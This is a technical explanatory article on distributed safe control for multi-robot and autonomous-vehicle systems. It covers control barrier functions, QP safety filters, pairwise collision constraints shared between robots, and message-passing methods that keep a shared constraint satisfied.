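# Distributed safe control of interacting autonomous vehicles and collaborative robots

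## What has to be kept safe, and why local information makes it hard

Distributed safe control is a branch of control engineering for groups of autonomous machines that share a space. Each machine uses its own sensors and computer to choose its movements many times a second, and the aim is that none ever hits another machine or a person. The problem arises with driverless taxis, lorries in convoy, warehouse robots and robot arms that work beside people.

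Two examples show most of what makes distributed safe control difficult. In the first, two driverless cars travel at 25 m/s towards the point where a ramp joins a motorway lane, and would reach it at about the same moment. Either could slow down and let the other go first. If both hold their speed, they collide, and if both brake equally, they still arrive together, only later. The safe acceleration for each car therefore depends on what the other is about to do.

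The second scene is a warehouse where two mobile robots approach a crossing between storage racks and a worker stands in one of the aisles. The racks hide the robots from each other until the last few metres. One robot detects the worker and could swerve, but that would take it into the path of the other robot, which has not detected the worker.

Control engineers describe both scenes in the same terms. An agent is one machine that senses, decides and moves for itself. Its state consists of the quantities that describe it at one moment, usually position and velocity, and the states of all the agents together make up the joint state. The safe set contains every joint state in which all the safety conditions hold and can continue to hold. For example, a car 10 m behind a stationary lorry has not hit anything yet, but at 25 m/s it is already outside the safe set because ordinary brakes cannot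 stop it in time. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it, and proving a controller safe usually means proving that it makes the safe set forward invariant.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this notion of safety, that bad things do not happen, to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its counterpart is liveness, the property that good things eventually happen. For vehicles and robots, liveness mostly means reaching their goals, so a fleet that never moves is safe but not live.

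### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Much of the theory rests on a device called the control barrier function, or CBF. Write x for the state, u for the command, and x′ = f(x) + g(x)u for the way the state changes over time: f describes what happens without any command, and g describes what the command adds. Then choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so that h acts as a safety margin. The function h is a CBF if, at every state, the machine has at least one available command u for which

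dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The function α can be any continuous function that is zero at zero and strictly increasing. A constant times h is the simplest choice.

This keeps the system in the set because h is zero on the edge, so the right-hand side is also zero and the margin cannot shrink further. Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that this condition on the edge is necessary and sufficient for invariance, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish there. Inside the set the margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls towards zero along with the margin. If α(h) = γh for some constant γ, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

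Earlier versions of the idea required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which would forbid a robot from ever moving closer to anything. The modern condition is much weaker. Ames and colleagues prove that if h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the edge of the set, then any controller that picks permitted commands, and whose commands do not jump as the state changes, makes the set forward invariant. Conversely, if such a controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set with the same kind of edge, then h satisfies the CBF condition on that set for some α. So the condition does not rule out any set of this kind that such a controller could keep safe.

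The usual way to apply the condition is to leave the existing controller alone and correct its output. The nominal controller pursues the task and may ignore safety altogether. A safety filter sits behind it and changes its command as little as possible so that the result meets the safety constraints. For a known state x the CBF condition is a linear inequality in u, so the correction is a quadratic program (QP), an optimization with a squared cost and linear constraints:

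minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Computers can solve such problems at every control step. The formulation has hardly changed since. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), which is about assembling controllers from parts, starts from the same quadratic program with a linear α.

Ames and colleagues describe a hardware test on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless balanced. The nominal controller tracked a tilt that swung past the 15° safety limit. Without the safety filter, the machine exceeded that limit, and a kick toppled it. The filter prevented both failures. The small onboard computer took 0.4 milliseconds on average to solve each quadratic program (QP).

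### One robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and has to stay at least 1 m away. Let d be the distance to the wall and h = d − 1. If the software sets the robot's speed directly, u is the rate at which d changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. Then dh/dt = u, and with α(h) = h the condition becomes u ≥ −(d − 1).

At 3 m from the wall the robot may therefore approach at no more than 2 m/s. At 2 m the cap is 1 m/s, and at 1 m the robot may not approach at all. If the nominal controller commands 3 m/s when the robot is 3 m away, the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s, but it leaves a command of 1.5 m/s unchanged. A robot that starts 3 m away and always drives at the cap has 0.74 m of margin left after one second and 0.10 m after three. If an error leaves the robot 0.8 m from the wall, then h = −0.2 and the condition requires it to back away at 0.2 m/s or faster.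 The theorem covers this return towards the safe set, which is a large part of the method's practical appeal.

The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 0.5h, the cap at 3 m drops to 1 m/s, so the robot slows down early. With α(h) = 5h, the cap is 10 m/s, and the filter does nothing until the robot is close. Real computers also issue commands at intervals, so the robot holds each speed until the next command. If it starts 3 m away and holds 2 m/s for more than a second, it ends up too near the wall. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a discrete-time version, in which the margin may shrink by at most a fraction s of its value per step. With s = 1, the filter only checks that the next state is still safe, and as s approaches zero, it intervenes earlier and more gently.

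Most machines cannot change their speed instantly, and for them h = d − 1 is the wrong function. Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s² and is moving at 2.5 m/s when it is 3 m away. It needs 2.5²/2, or about 3.1 m, to stop, but it has only 2 m before h reaches zero. Although h is still 2, no command can keep it from becoming negative. The same defect appears in dh/dt, which is now the negative of the current speed. It does not contain the braking command, so the filter cannot meet the condition by adjusting that command.

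Ames and colleagues describe one remedy: pick a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h as the smallest margin that would occur if the machine began the manoeuvre now. With a maximum braking rate a and a speed v towards the wall, h = d − 1 − v²/(2a). In the example, h is −1.1, so the state is correctly classed as unsafe. No such formula was available for the Segway, whose motors accept at most 15 volts in either direction, so the engineers computed the safe set numerically on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 combinations of speed, tilt and tilt rate.

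### Many agents, each with part of the picture

If a second robot replaces the wall, the margin h depends on the states of both robots, so dh/dt contains both of their commands. In the simplest version, h is the squared distance between the robots minus the square of the minimum allowed distance. A safety condition that depends on the commands of more than one agent is called a coupling constraint. Neither robot can tell whether its own command satisfies the constraint unless it knows or assumes something about the other's command.

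*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates properties that one agent can check from its own state, such as a speed limit or the distance to an obstacle, from those that depend on the joint state. Avoiding collisions between agents and keeping the agents within radio contact of one another are both joint-state properties.

The number of constraints also grows quadratically with the number of agents, because any of the N(N−1)/2 pairs among N agents might collide. Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, measured how this affects computing time. The Robotarium is a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers upload control programs to run on small wheeled robots. Some of those programs treat the robots as points and contain no collision avoidance, so the laboratory puts a safety filter behind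 every program by default. Pickem and colleagues timed one quadratic program (QP) for the whole group against a separate small QP for each robot that covers only its neighbours.

| Robots | Pairs | One QP for the group | One QP per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5.6 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 40 | 780 | 11.6 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 100 | 4,950 | 78.0 ms | 5.4 ms |

The overhead camera that tracks the robots delivers a new picture every 33 ms, but at 100 robots the single QP takes more than twice that long to solve. The small QPs stay small because, with a safety distance of 8 cm, no more than 26 other robots fit within 20 cm of any robot, however large the group. The laboratory had about 20 robots at the time. The researchers solved the small QPs on one desktop computer and divided the total time by the number of robots, so the figures exclude the time needed for sensing and messages.

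As robots are added, the computation needed to find the safe set grows much faster than the computation needed to solve the QP. The Segway's grid has about 420,000 points. Two Segways that had to avoid each other would need a grid over both states at once, which at the same resolution would have about 180 billion points, even without including their positions. Garg, Zhang and colleagues report that engineers who use such grid methods for groups break the problem into pairs, which means the guarantee no longer covers the whole group.

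An agent can safely attend only to its neighbours as long as it learns of each one early enough. Two warehouse robots driving towards each other, each at 1.5 m/s and able to brake at 1 m/s², need 2.25 m between them just to stop, plus whatever clearance the rules demand. If a rack blocks their view until they are 2 m apart, no controller that allows that speed can stop them in time. Radio can help around corners, but its range is also limited. In *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) model the communication graph, which records which agents can exchange messages with each other, as a function of the agents' positions. Links appear and vanish as the agents move, so a controller designed for a fixed graph may issue discontinuous commands, which undermines the usual invariance proofs.

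### Who decides, and from what information

Under centralized control, one computer knows every state and chooses every command, so it can solve the joint QP exactly. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) starts from this case, then divides the computation among the robots because centralized control scales poorly and reacts slowly as the group grows. Under decentralized control, each agent chooses its own command from what it senses, without negotiating. Under distributed control, each agent also chooses its own command, but it first exchanges computed values with its neighbours. Researchers use these terms loosely. Garg, Zhang and colleagues found papers that call a method decentralized although its agents communicate constantly, so it is worth checking what the agents in a given paper send each other.

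An agent with less information has to act more cautiously. Cheng and colleagues note that when designers split a shared constraint into local pieces, the pieces can be stricter than the original and can rule out safe commands. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026) describes it as an open question how far filters can rely on local measurements, with very little communication and only a partial model of the system. It proposes local filters that approximate the centralized one, and proves a bound on how far the resulting motion can drift from the centralized result. The test case was frequency control in a power grid, not traffic.

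Rival driverless taxis that meet on a street today also operate under something like decentralized control. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports that in October 2026 pedestrians filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab in a three-way standoff. A Chinese account of the video, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places it on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room, and after several attempts the road was still blocked. According to 快科技, each car relied only on its own sensors and software and could not communicate with cars of another brand. Days later, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported another stalemate in the same city.

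Liveness failed on that street, and a safety filter does not provide it. If the robot at the wall has a goal 0.5 m from the wall, it creeps towards the 1 m line forever. A filter can also prevent arrival when the goal is inside the safe set. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts from nominal controllers that would reach such a goal from anywhere, and examines how adding the filter can create new resting points away from the goal, or loops that the system never leaves. With several agents, the result can be deadlock, a safe standstill in which no agent reaches its goal. Designers often put progress towards the goal into the same QP as a soft constraint, which the solver may violate for a penalty, and keep safety as a hard constraint, so progress usually gives way when the two conflict.

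### What a guarantee assumes

The theorems are exact, so any doubt is about whether their assumptions hold. Most guarantees for groups of machines require a correct model of the dynamics, accurate sensing, a bound on delay, cooperative neighbours, and, at every moment, a command that satisfies all the constraints at once.

An error in the model weakens the guarantee but does not necessarily ruin it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that under disturbances a somewhat larger set stays invariant instead of the original one. If wheel slip can add up to 0.2 m/s to the speed at which the robot approaches the wall, the filter with α(h) = h ensures only that dh/dt ≥ −h − 0.2, and the margin h can fall to −0.2. The robot then stays at least 0.8 m from the wall instead of 1 m.

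Designers can make up for the lost distance if they know how large the errors can get. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) assume upper bounds on the disturbance and on the error in the estimated state. They tighten the constraint to allow for the worst disturbance and shrink the safe set to allow for the worst estimation error. For example, a robot that must stay 1 m from a wall, but whose sensor may overstate distances by 10 cm, would keep a measured distance of 1.1 m. The safety proof holds as long as the errors stay within their bounds, but the bound for a camera in heavy rain may be the hardest number in the design to justify.

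Delay acts like a sensing error that grows with speed. If a car is travelling at 25 m/s, the position reported in a message 0.2 seconds old is off by 5 m. No fixed safety margin can cover this error unless the age of the information has an upper limit, because otherwise the error can grow without limit.

Assumptions about cooperation are easy to overlook because they are often built into the definitions. Distributed CBFs, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues define them, assume that all agents coordinate to satisfy the shared condition. Other designs assume that a neighbour will hold its velocity or, in the worst case, that it is actively pursuing the agent. On the motorway ramp, a car that relies on the other to make half the room is in trouble if the other does nothing, but a car that prepares for pursuit may never merge.

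Last, at least one command must satisfy all the constraints at once. If a person walks towards a warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s from 2 m ahead, a rack stands 1.2 m behind it, and the robot has to keep 1 m from both, there may be no such command. With α(h) = h, the constraint for the person requires the robot to retreat at 0.5 m/s or more, but the one for the rack allows at most 0.2 m/s, so the QP has no solution. Motor and brake limits rule out still more commands. Researchers are still working on such conflicts. For systems whose dynamics and constraints are both linear, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that certify in advance a region where a command always exists. Wang and colleagues point out that adding robots to a group can be enough to leave no permitted command. When that happens,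 their robots brake as hard as they can, which they prove always avoids collisions among robots that all follow the same rule.

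## Splitting a collision constraint between two robots

Wang and colleagues give every robot the same safety filter, which contains one coupling constraint for each pair of robots that might collide. They call the full set of constraints safety barrier certificates. Each robot enforces a fixed share of every constraint that involves it, so it does not need its neighbour's next command in advance, as long as the neighbour enforces its own share.

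In their model, each robot is a point in the plane controlled by its acceleration. Robot i can accelerate or brake at no more than α_i, which is a number, not the function α in the CBF condition.

### From braking distance to a speed margin

Let D be the distance between the centres of robots i and j, D_s the smallest distance allowed, and v = −dD/dt the speed at which the robots approach each other. Only motion along the line between them contributes to v, because sideways motion doesn't bring them closer.

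If both robots brake as hard as they can, v falls at the rate α_i + α_j and reaches zero after v/(α_i + α_j) seconds. During that time the distance shrinks by v²/(2(α_i + α_j)), and this has to fit into the D − D_s metres that are available. Solving for v gives the greatest safe closing speed:

v_max = √(2(α_i + α_j)(D − D_s)).

The safety margin is the difference between this speed and the actual one:

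h_ij = √(2(α_i + α_j)(D − D_s)) + dD/dt.

The sign is a plus because dD/dt is negative while the robots approach each other. The braking-distance argument is the same as for the robot and the wall, except that the margin is now a speed, in metres per second, and both robots brake. Only their relative speed has to reach zero, so two robots driving side by side at 1 m/s satisfy the constraint.

Suppose each robot can brake at 2 m/s², D_s is 1 m, and the robots are 3 m apart and approaching head-on at a closing speed of 3 m/s. The greatest safe closing speed is √(2 × 4 × 2) = 4 m/s, so h = 4 − 3 = 1.

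For the CBF condition, Wang and colleagues choose dh/dt ≥ −γh³ with a positive constant γ. The cube leaves robots almost free while the margin is large and tightens sharply as it runs out: with γ = 1, h may fall at a rate of 8 when it is 2, at a rate of 1 when it is 1, and at a rate of only 0.125 when it is 0.5. Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = d²D/dt² − (α_i + α_j)v/v_max.

In the example the last term is 4 × 3/4 = 3, so the condition reads d²D/dt² − 3 ≥ −1. The pair must therefore accelerate apart at 2 m/s² or more, which is half of the 4 m/s² that the two can manage together. The same sum for other closing speeds, still at a distance of 3 m, shows how the filter comes in:

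| Closing speed | Margin h | Braking required of the pair | Each robot's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 1.5 | none | none |
| 3 m/s | 1 | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 3.5 m/s | 0.5 | 3.4 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| 4 m/s | 0 | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

At this distance, the constraint does not affect robots that hold a closing speed below about 2.6 m/s. At 4 m/s they are on the edge of the safe set, with no margin left, and both have to brake at their limits because full braking defines that edge.

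### Two halves of one inequality

Before anyone can divide the work, the constraint has to be written in terms of the two commands. Let Δp be the vector from robot j to robot i, and let u_i and u_j be the two acceleration commands, also vectors. Multiplying the condition by D turns it into

−Δp · (u_i − u_j) ≤ b_ij, with b_ij = D(γh_ij³ − (α_i + α_j)v/v_max) + s².

Here s is the sideways part of the relative velocity, which carries the robots apart without braking as they pass each other. Since b_ij depends only on the current positions and velocities, the constraint is linear in the commands, as a QP requires. The pair has to brake when b_ij is negative and has some margin when it is positive. In the example, b_ij = 3(1 − 3) = −6.

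Wang and colleagues then replace the joint constraint by one inequality for each robot:

−Δp · u_i ≤ (α_i/(α_i + α_j)) b_ij

Δp · u_j ≤ (α_j/(α_i + α_j)) b_ij.

Adding the two constraints gives the joint constraint, because the left sides sum to −Δp · (u_i − u_j) and the fractions on the right sum to 1. The joint constraint therefore holds if each robot satisfies its own. With equal limits, each right side in the example is −3. Since Δp is 3 m long, each robot must brake at 1 m/s² or more.

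The constraint is split in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, so the more agile robot does more of the avoiding. If the limits were 3 and 1 m/s² instead of 2 and 2, their sum would still be 4, and the pair would still have to brake at a combined 2 m/s². The shares would become 1.5 and 0.5 m/s², half of each robot's limit. An equal split would already require the weaker robot to brake at its limit of 1 m/s², and at a closing speed of 4 m/s it would require 2 m/s², which that robot cannot reach. With the proportional split, both robots reach their limits at the same moment, on the edge of the safe set.

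Fixed obstacles are treated as agents that issue no commands, so the robot's share is the whole constraint and v_max includes only the robot's own limit. If the object approaching at 3 m/s from 3 m away were a cart that holds its velocity, the greatest safe closing speed would be √(2 × 2 × 2), or about 2.8 m/s, and the state would already be unsafe. Both the safe set and the split therefore assume that the robots cooperate, and the guarantee no longer holds if one of them does not brake its share.

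The theorem for cooperating robots guarantees that no pair ever comes closer than D_s if the group starts in the safe set and every robot always issues commands that satisfy its inequalities. The theorem assumes that such commands exist, and when they do not, the proof relies on the braking fallback.

Splitting the constraint rules out many pairs of commands that satisfy the joint constraint but break one of the halves. Suppose robot j is about to brake at 2 m/s² because its goal lies just ahead. This satisfies the joint constraint, so a central computer would not make robot i brake. But robot i has no access to j's planned command, so it brakes at 1 m/s². Wang and colleagues note that interventions have to happen earlier than in the centralized case. They offer a relaxed certificate that allows some of the excluded commands. Exchanging messages about the commands could allow more.

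### How far a robot has to look

A robot need not enforce a constraint for every other robot in the building. Wang and colleagues prove that robot i may ignore all robots farther away than

D_N = D_s + (∛(2(α_i + α_max)/γ) + β_i + β_max)² / (2(α_i + α_min)),

where β_i is its own top speed, β_max the highest top speed in the group, and α_min and α_max the lowest and highest acceleration limits. The proof takes the worst case. Beyond this radius the margin is so large that two robots could drive at each other at top speed, with both still accelerating, and h would shrink more slowly than γh³ permits. The constraint then holds by itself.

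With the example's limits and a top speed of 1.5 m/s for every robot, the cube root is 2 and the radius is 1 + (2 + 3)²/8, or about 4.1 m. At that distance, v_max is 5 m/s and h is at least 2, so the margin may fall at a rate of 8. The two robots can make it fall at a rate of at most 4 + 4 × 3/5 = 6.4.

Raising γ from 1 to 8 shortens the radius to 3 m, because the robots are then allowed to brake later and harder. The radius stays above 2.1 m, the braking distance plus D_s, however large γ is. A designer can therefore choose γ to keep the radius within sensor range, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Changing γ does not help if a rack hides the neighbour from the sensors.

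The radius also limits the number of neighbours, as at the Robotarium, which keeps each robot's QP small. Wang and colleagues give the maximum number of neighbours as (D_N/D_s)², rounded up, but this is too low. If D_N equals D_s, the formula allows one neighbour, but six can stand around a robot at exactly that distance. Their conclusion still holds because the true maximum, though larger, does not depend on the size of the group.

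### Simulations, robots and computing time

The standard test for such a filter is to put all the robots on a collision course. Wang and colleagues placed 20 simulated robots evenly around a circle and told each to drive to the opposite side, so without a filter all 20 would meet in the middle. One run used the QP for the whole group and another used the split constraints. In both runs, every robot got through without a collision.

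With the split constraints, the robots moved much more slowly near one another and took longer to finish than in the centralized run, as the theory predicts. The published snapshots end at time step 1,000 for the centralized run and step 5,000 for the decentralized run. The difference between these end points doesn't measure the slowdown, partly because the robots in the decentralized run had different controller gains from one another.

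The two methods rank in the opposite order on computing time. The figures below are for one control step on a laptop with a 2.6 GHz processor. Both methods used the neighbourhood radius.

| Robots | One QP for the group | One robot's QP with split constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 ms | 6.00 ms |
| 60 | 28.8 ms | 5.99 ms |
| 100 | 238.3 ms | 8.05 ms |

The joint problem for 100 robots has 200 unknowns, two acceleration components for each robot, while a single robot's problem has two unknowns at any group size. With 100 robots, the central computer could issue four commands a second, and each robot on its own could issue more than a hundred, a difference of about 30 times. For up to 60 robots, the central computer can still update 30 times a second, which is enough for slow indoor machines, so speed of computation is a weak reason to split the problem for a small fleet in one hall. The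 speedup also requires a processor on every robot, because one machine solving 100 of the small problems in turn would need about 0.8 seconds, longer than the joint problem takes.

The hardware tests used Khepera III robots, which are small two-wheeled laboratory machines. Eight of them swapped places in a confined area, again with nominal controllers that would have made them collide, and all eight reached their goals. In a second experiment, five robots drove in formation between fixed obstacles, and the filter deformed the formation where the gaps were narrow. Wheeled robots cannot accelerate sideways as the model assumes, so an extra control layer made them behave approximately like the model's point robots. The experiments show that the method tolerates this approximation at laboratory speeds, but they did not measure how often it fails.

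The Robotarium's safety filter consists of the same certificates. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) shows four robots swapping places, with up to 20 updates a second. Some months later, Pickem and colleagues showed ten robots doing the same with more than 30 updates a second.

### From equal shares to unequal robots

*Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (Borrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the certificates with the avoidance shared equally between the robots, which the proportional split later corrected. It also used the reciprocal 1/h, which grows without limit at the edge of the safe set. The later version uses h itself, so the constraint still works for a robot that an error has pushed across the edge.

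*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) considers robots of unequal agility. It compares several ways of dividing the constraint. In each, the robots' shares add up to the full constraint, and the methods differ mainly in what a robot has to know. The split described above requires the relative position, the relative velocity and the neighbour's acceleration limit. A robot can sense the first two but not the acceleration limit, so it has to recognise its neighbour's type or receive a message.

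Their remedy is to have each robot estimate the other's acceleration limit. They use a variant of the split that also depends on the robot's own velocity, and prove that the pair remains safe as long as neither robot overestimates the other's limit. Each robot therefore starts with the lowest limit that any machine in the group might have, and raises its estimate when it sees its neighbour accelerate harder than that. Until then, it is more cautious than it needs to be.

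The same variant lets the two robots use different values of γ. The pair then behaves as if both robots used the average of the two values, weighted by acceleration limits, and no new risk arises. Designers can use γ to assign priority. In simulation, a robot with a large γ drove straight on while the other went around it. When the first robot had a small γ, it gave way. Wang and colleagues compare the effect to traffic making room for an ambulance.

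Their 2016 experiment put three Kheperas, with an acceleration limit of 2 m/s², on crossing courses with a Magellan Pro, a robot three times as wide with a limit of 0.5 m/s². In a head-on meeting, the ratio assigns four fifths of the braking to the Khepera. The Kheperas turned aside while the large robot kept going, and they resumed their own routes once it had almost reached its destination. A motion-capture system supplied all the positions, so the test provides little evidence about robots that have to detect one another with their own sensors.

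Pairwise certificates also work for drones. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness*, applied them to five palm-sized quadrotors. A drone that flies beneath another can crash in the downwash, so the forbidden zone around each one is a tall box with rounded edges. They found its height by flying one drone over another until the lower one became unstable. A single QP corrected the whole team's flight paths without splitting the constraints between drones.

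### Other ways to set the shares

The addition argument works for any two fractions that sum to 1, not only those set by the ratio of acceleration limits. *GJK-CBF* (2026), which deals with convex solid bodies instead of points, gives one robot the share β and the other 1 − β, and lets the user choose β. Its robots take velocities as commands, so they divide the allowed closing speed. If two such robots together may close at 2 m/s and β is 0.75, one may contribute 1.5 m/s and the other 0.5 m/s. A larger share therefore gives a robot more freedom in this example. Under the acceleration constraint, it does so only when b_ij is positive, and it restricts the robot more when b_ij is negative.

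A fixed ratio also ignores what each robot can do at a given moment. A car-like robot with a neighbour directly to its left cannot accelerate to the right, whatever its acceleration limit. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, recompute the share at every step. For each robot, they find the largest acceleration away from the neighbour that its heading, speed and motors permit, which gives a range of shares that both robots can carry out. Within this range, they assign a larger share to the robot that can more easily return to its intended motion. If the range is empty, no split works because the two robots together cannot brake hard enough.

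The simulations used up to 30 robots of five types in a square 11 m across, with 50 random trials for each group size. With 30 robots, a robot's QP had no solution in 3.48% of robot time steps with equal shares and 1.92% with the computed shares. Nearly all of the improvement came from the least manoeuvrable robots. The rate fell from 13.5% to 6.6% for robots that can only drive forwards, but did not improve for robots that can accelerate in any direction.

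The safety theorem of Kim and colleagues holds only while every QP has a solution, and with 30 robots, pairs broke the required distance about five times per trial, by 1.8 cm on average. For most of the types, that distance includes some padding, so a violation does not necessarily mean contact. About 90% of the robots reached their goals. A filter that treats every neighbour as a worst-case obstacle had between one and two violations per trial, but with the same nominal controller only 1% of its robots reached their goals, because robots in a crowd can barely move unless they assume their neighbours will also help avoid collisions.

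Computing the shares requires information that the fixed ratio mostly did not need. How easily a robot can return to its course depends on its destination, which its neighbour cannot sense. If the two robots use different estimates and each computes a share of 0.4 for itself, their combined braking falls a fifth short of what is required, even though each robot meets the share it computed.

One way to ensure agreement is to have the robots settle each case between themselves. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), neighbouring robots bid for each constraint, and the lower bidder enforces all of it. A robot's bid is the squared change to its nominal command needed to satisfy the constraint alone, or infinity if that would exceed its acceleration limit. In the head-on example, if the other robot holds its speed,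 the lower bidder has to brake at 2 m/s², exactly its limit, which is a squared change of 4. If both robots braked at 1 m/s², the squared changes would total 2, so the auction is less efficient for equal robots meeting head-on. It works better in a crowd, where each robot has fewer constraints to satisfy at once and one robot in a pair can often step aside with hardly any change to its command. The evidence so far consists of simulations with 3, 8 and 20 robots in a square 6 m across, in which the robots stayed a safe distance apart.

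Unlike a proportional split, assigning the whole constraint to one robot leaves the other with no constraint to obey for this pair, so it might speed up. The safety theorem in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) requires that the responsible robot never underestimates how hard its neighbour accelerates towards it, and that every local QP has a solution. Assuming that the neighbour holds its velocity is not enough if it may accelerate towards the responsible robot.

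The same work moves the assignment from the auction to a central optimizer, which has data on every pair of robots and broadcasts which robot is responsible for each constraint. This probably has no advantage over the auction. To keep the problem tractable, Autenrieb and colleagues assume that the cost of one assignment does not depend on the others. No term in the program then connects one pair with another, so the solution gives each constraint to whichever of the two robots has the lower cost, which the two could determine themselves by comparing bids.

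On roads shared with people, an autonomous vehicle cannot decide how much responsibility for avoiding a collision another person will accept. Some researchers therefore try to learn the division of responsibility from recordings. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) presents a method for learning a single division for each situation. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, learn a probability distribution instead, because two drivers may divide responsibility in different ways in the same situation.

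One approach keeps the joint constraint whole and attaches a weight to each driver's departure from their desired action. A larger weight penalizes departure more, so that driver gives way less. If the two drivers in the head-on example had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first would brake at 0.4 m/s² and the second at 1.6 m/s², ignoring some small penalty terms. The weights can't be observed, so a network estimates them. Training runs these estimates through the optimization, compares the resulting accelerations with the recorded ones, and adjusts the network.

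The data were five minutes of drone footage of one intersection. Remy and colleagues tested the learned weights by predicting where the cars would be over the next second. The predictions were off by about 0.2 m on average, and 9% missed by more than 1 m at some point. That share was 49% when every car was predicted to simply accelerate to 10 m/s, the goal assumed in the model. It was only 1.3% for a network of the same design that predicted the accelerations directly, without responsibility weights. The weights therefore explain much, but far from all, of how drivers accommodate one another.

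In one scene, the car that arrived last received more of the responsibility as it neared the junction, which is consistent with custom. But because most cars in the footage drove at constant speed, two variants of the model gave every car the same weight in every scene. The model's safety constraint is also soft, so that it can reproduce drivers who leave little safety margin. A vehicle that used the learned shares to predict people would still need its own hard constraint.

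## Meeting a shared constraint by exchanging messages

A fixed split is safe but can restrict robots more than necessary. In the head-on example, robot i must brake even though robot j already plans to brake hard enough for both. If they exchanged messages, robot j could satisfy the whole constraint alone and robot i could keep its speed.

Finding the better division takes several rounds of messages, and the robots keep moving in the meantime. Each robot sends its motors a command at every control step, even if the exchange has not finished, so the commands sent before it finishes have to be safe too.

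### Unfinished answers can be unsafe

Suppose two agents have commands u₁ and u₂, each a single number, and at this moment their CBF condition is

u₁ + 2u₂ + 3 + 2 ≤ 0.

Agent 1 has the coefficient of u₁ and the constant 3, and agent 2 has the coefficient of u₂ and the constant 2. Both nominal commands are zero, and the penalty for departing from them is (u₁² + u₂²)/2.

With a fixed split, agent 1 enforces u₁ + 3 ≤ 0 and agent 2 enforces 2u₂ + 2 ≤ 0. Their commands are −3 and −1, at a total cost of 5. A central computer would compute −1 and −2, at a total cost of 2.5. Agent 2's command has twice the weight in the constraint, so shifting some of the effort from agent 1 to agent 2 lowers the total cost.

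Agents can find this optimum without a central computer by using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Each agent picks the command that minimizes its own objective plus λ times its term on the left-hand side, which gives −λ and −2λ, and λ increases while the constraint is violated. If λ starts at zero and increases each round by a tenth of the remaining violation, the left-hand side is 5 at first, 2.5 after one round and 1.25 after two. It keeps halving but never reaches zero, so the commands violate the constraint in every round.

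Tan and Dimarogonas argue in *Distributed implementation of control barrier functions for multi-agent systems* that existing distributed optimization methods converge fairly quickly but don't guarantee that the constraint holds before they converge. By then, the group may have left the safe set.

### One extra number for each agent

Tan and Dimarogonas published a method in 2022 that keeps the constraint satisfied throughout. Write the shared constraint as a sum over agents, with a term a_i · u_i + b_i for each agent i. The coefficient a_i measures how strongly the agent's command affects the safety margin, and b_i is the agent's part of the constant. Each agent also keeps an auxiliary number y_i, sends it to its neighbours, and solves a small QP of its own:

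minimize ½‖u_i − u_nom,i‖² subject to a_i · u_i + Σ(y_i − y_j) + b_i ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of agent i. The y values are fixed numbers while the agent solves this QP, so its own command is the only unknown.

For every link between two agents, y_i − y_j appears in one agent's constraint and y_j − y_i in the other's. These terms cancel when the local constraints are added, leaving the shared constraint. The shared constraint therefore holds for any values of y, provided every local QP has a solution. Changing y only moves shares of the constraint from one agent to another, and setting every y to zero gives back a fixed split.

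In the example, agent 1 enforces u₁ + (y₁ − y₂) + 3 ≤ 0 and agent 2 enforces 2u₂ + (y₂ − y₁) + 2 ≤ 0.

| y₁ − y₂ | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ + 2u₂ + 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | 3.125 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
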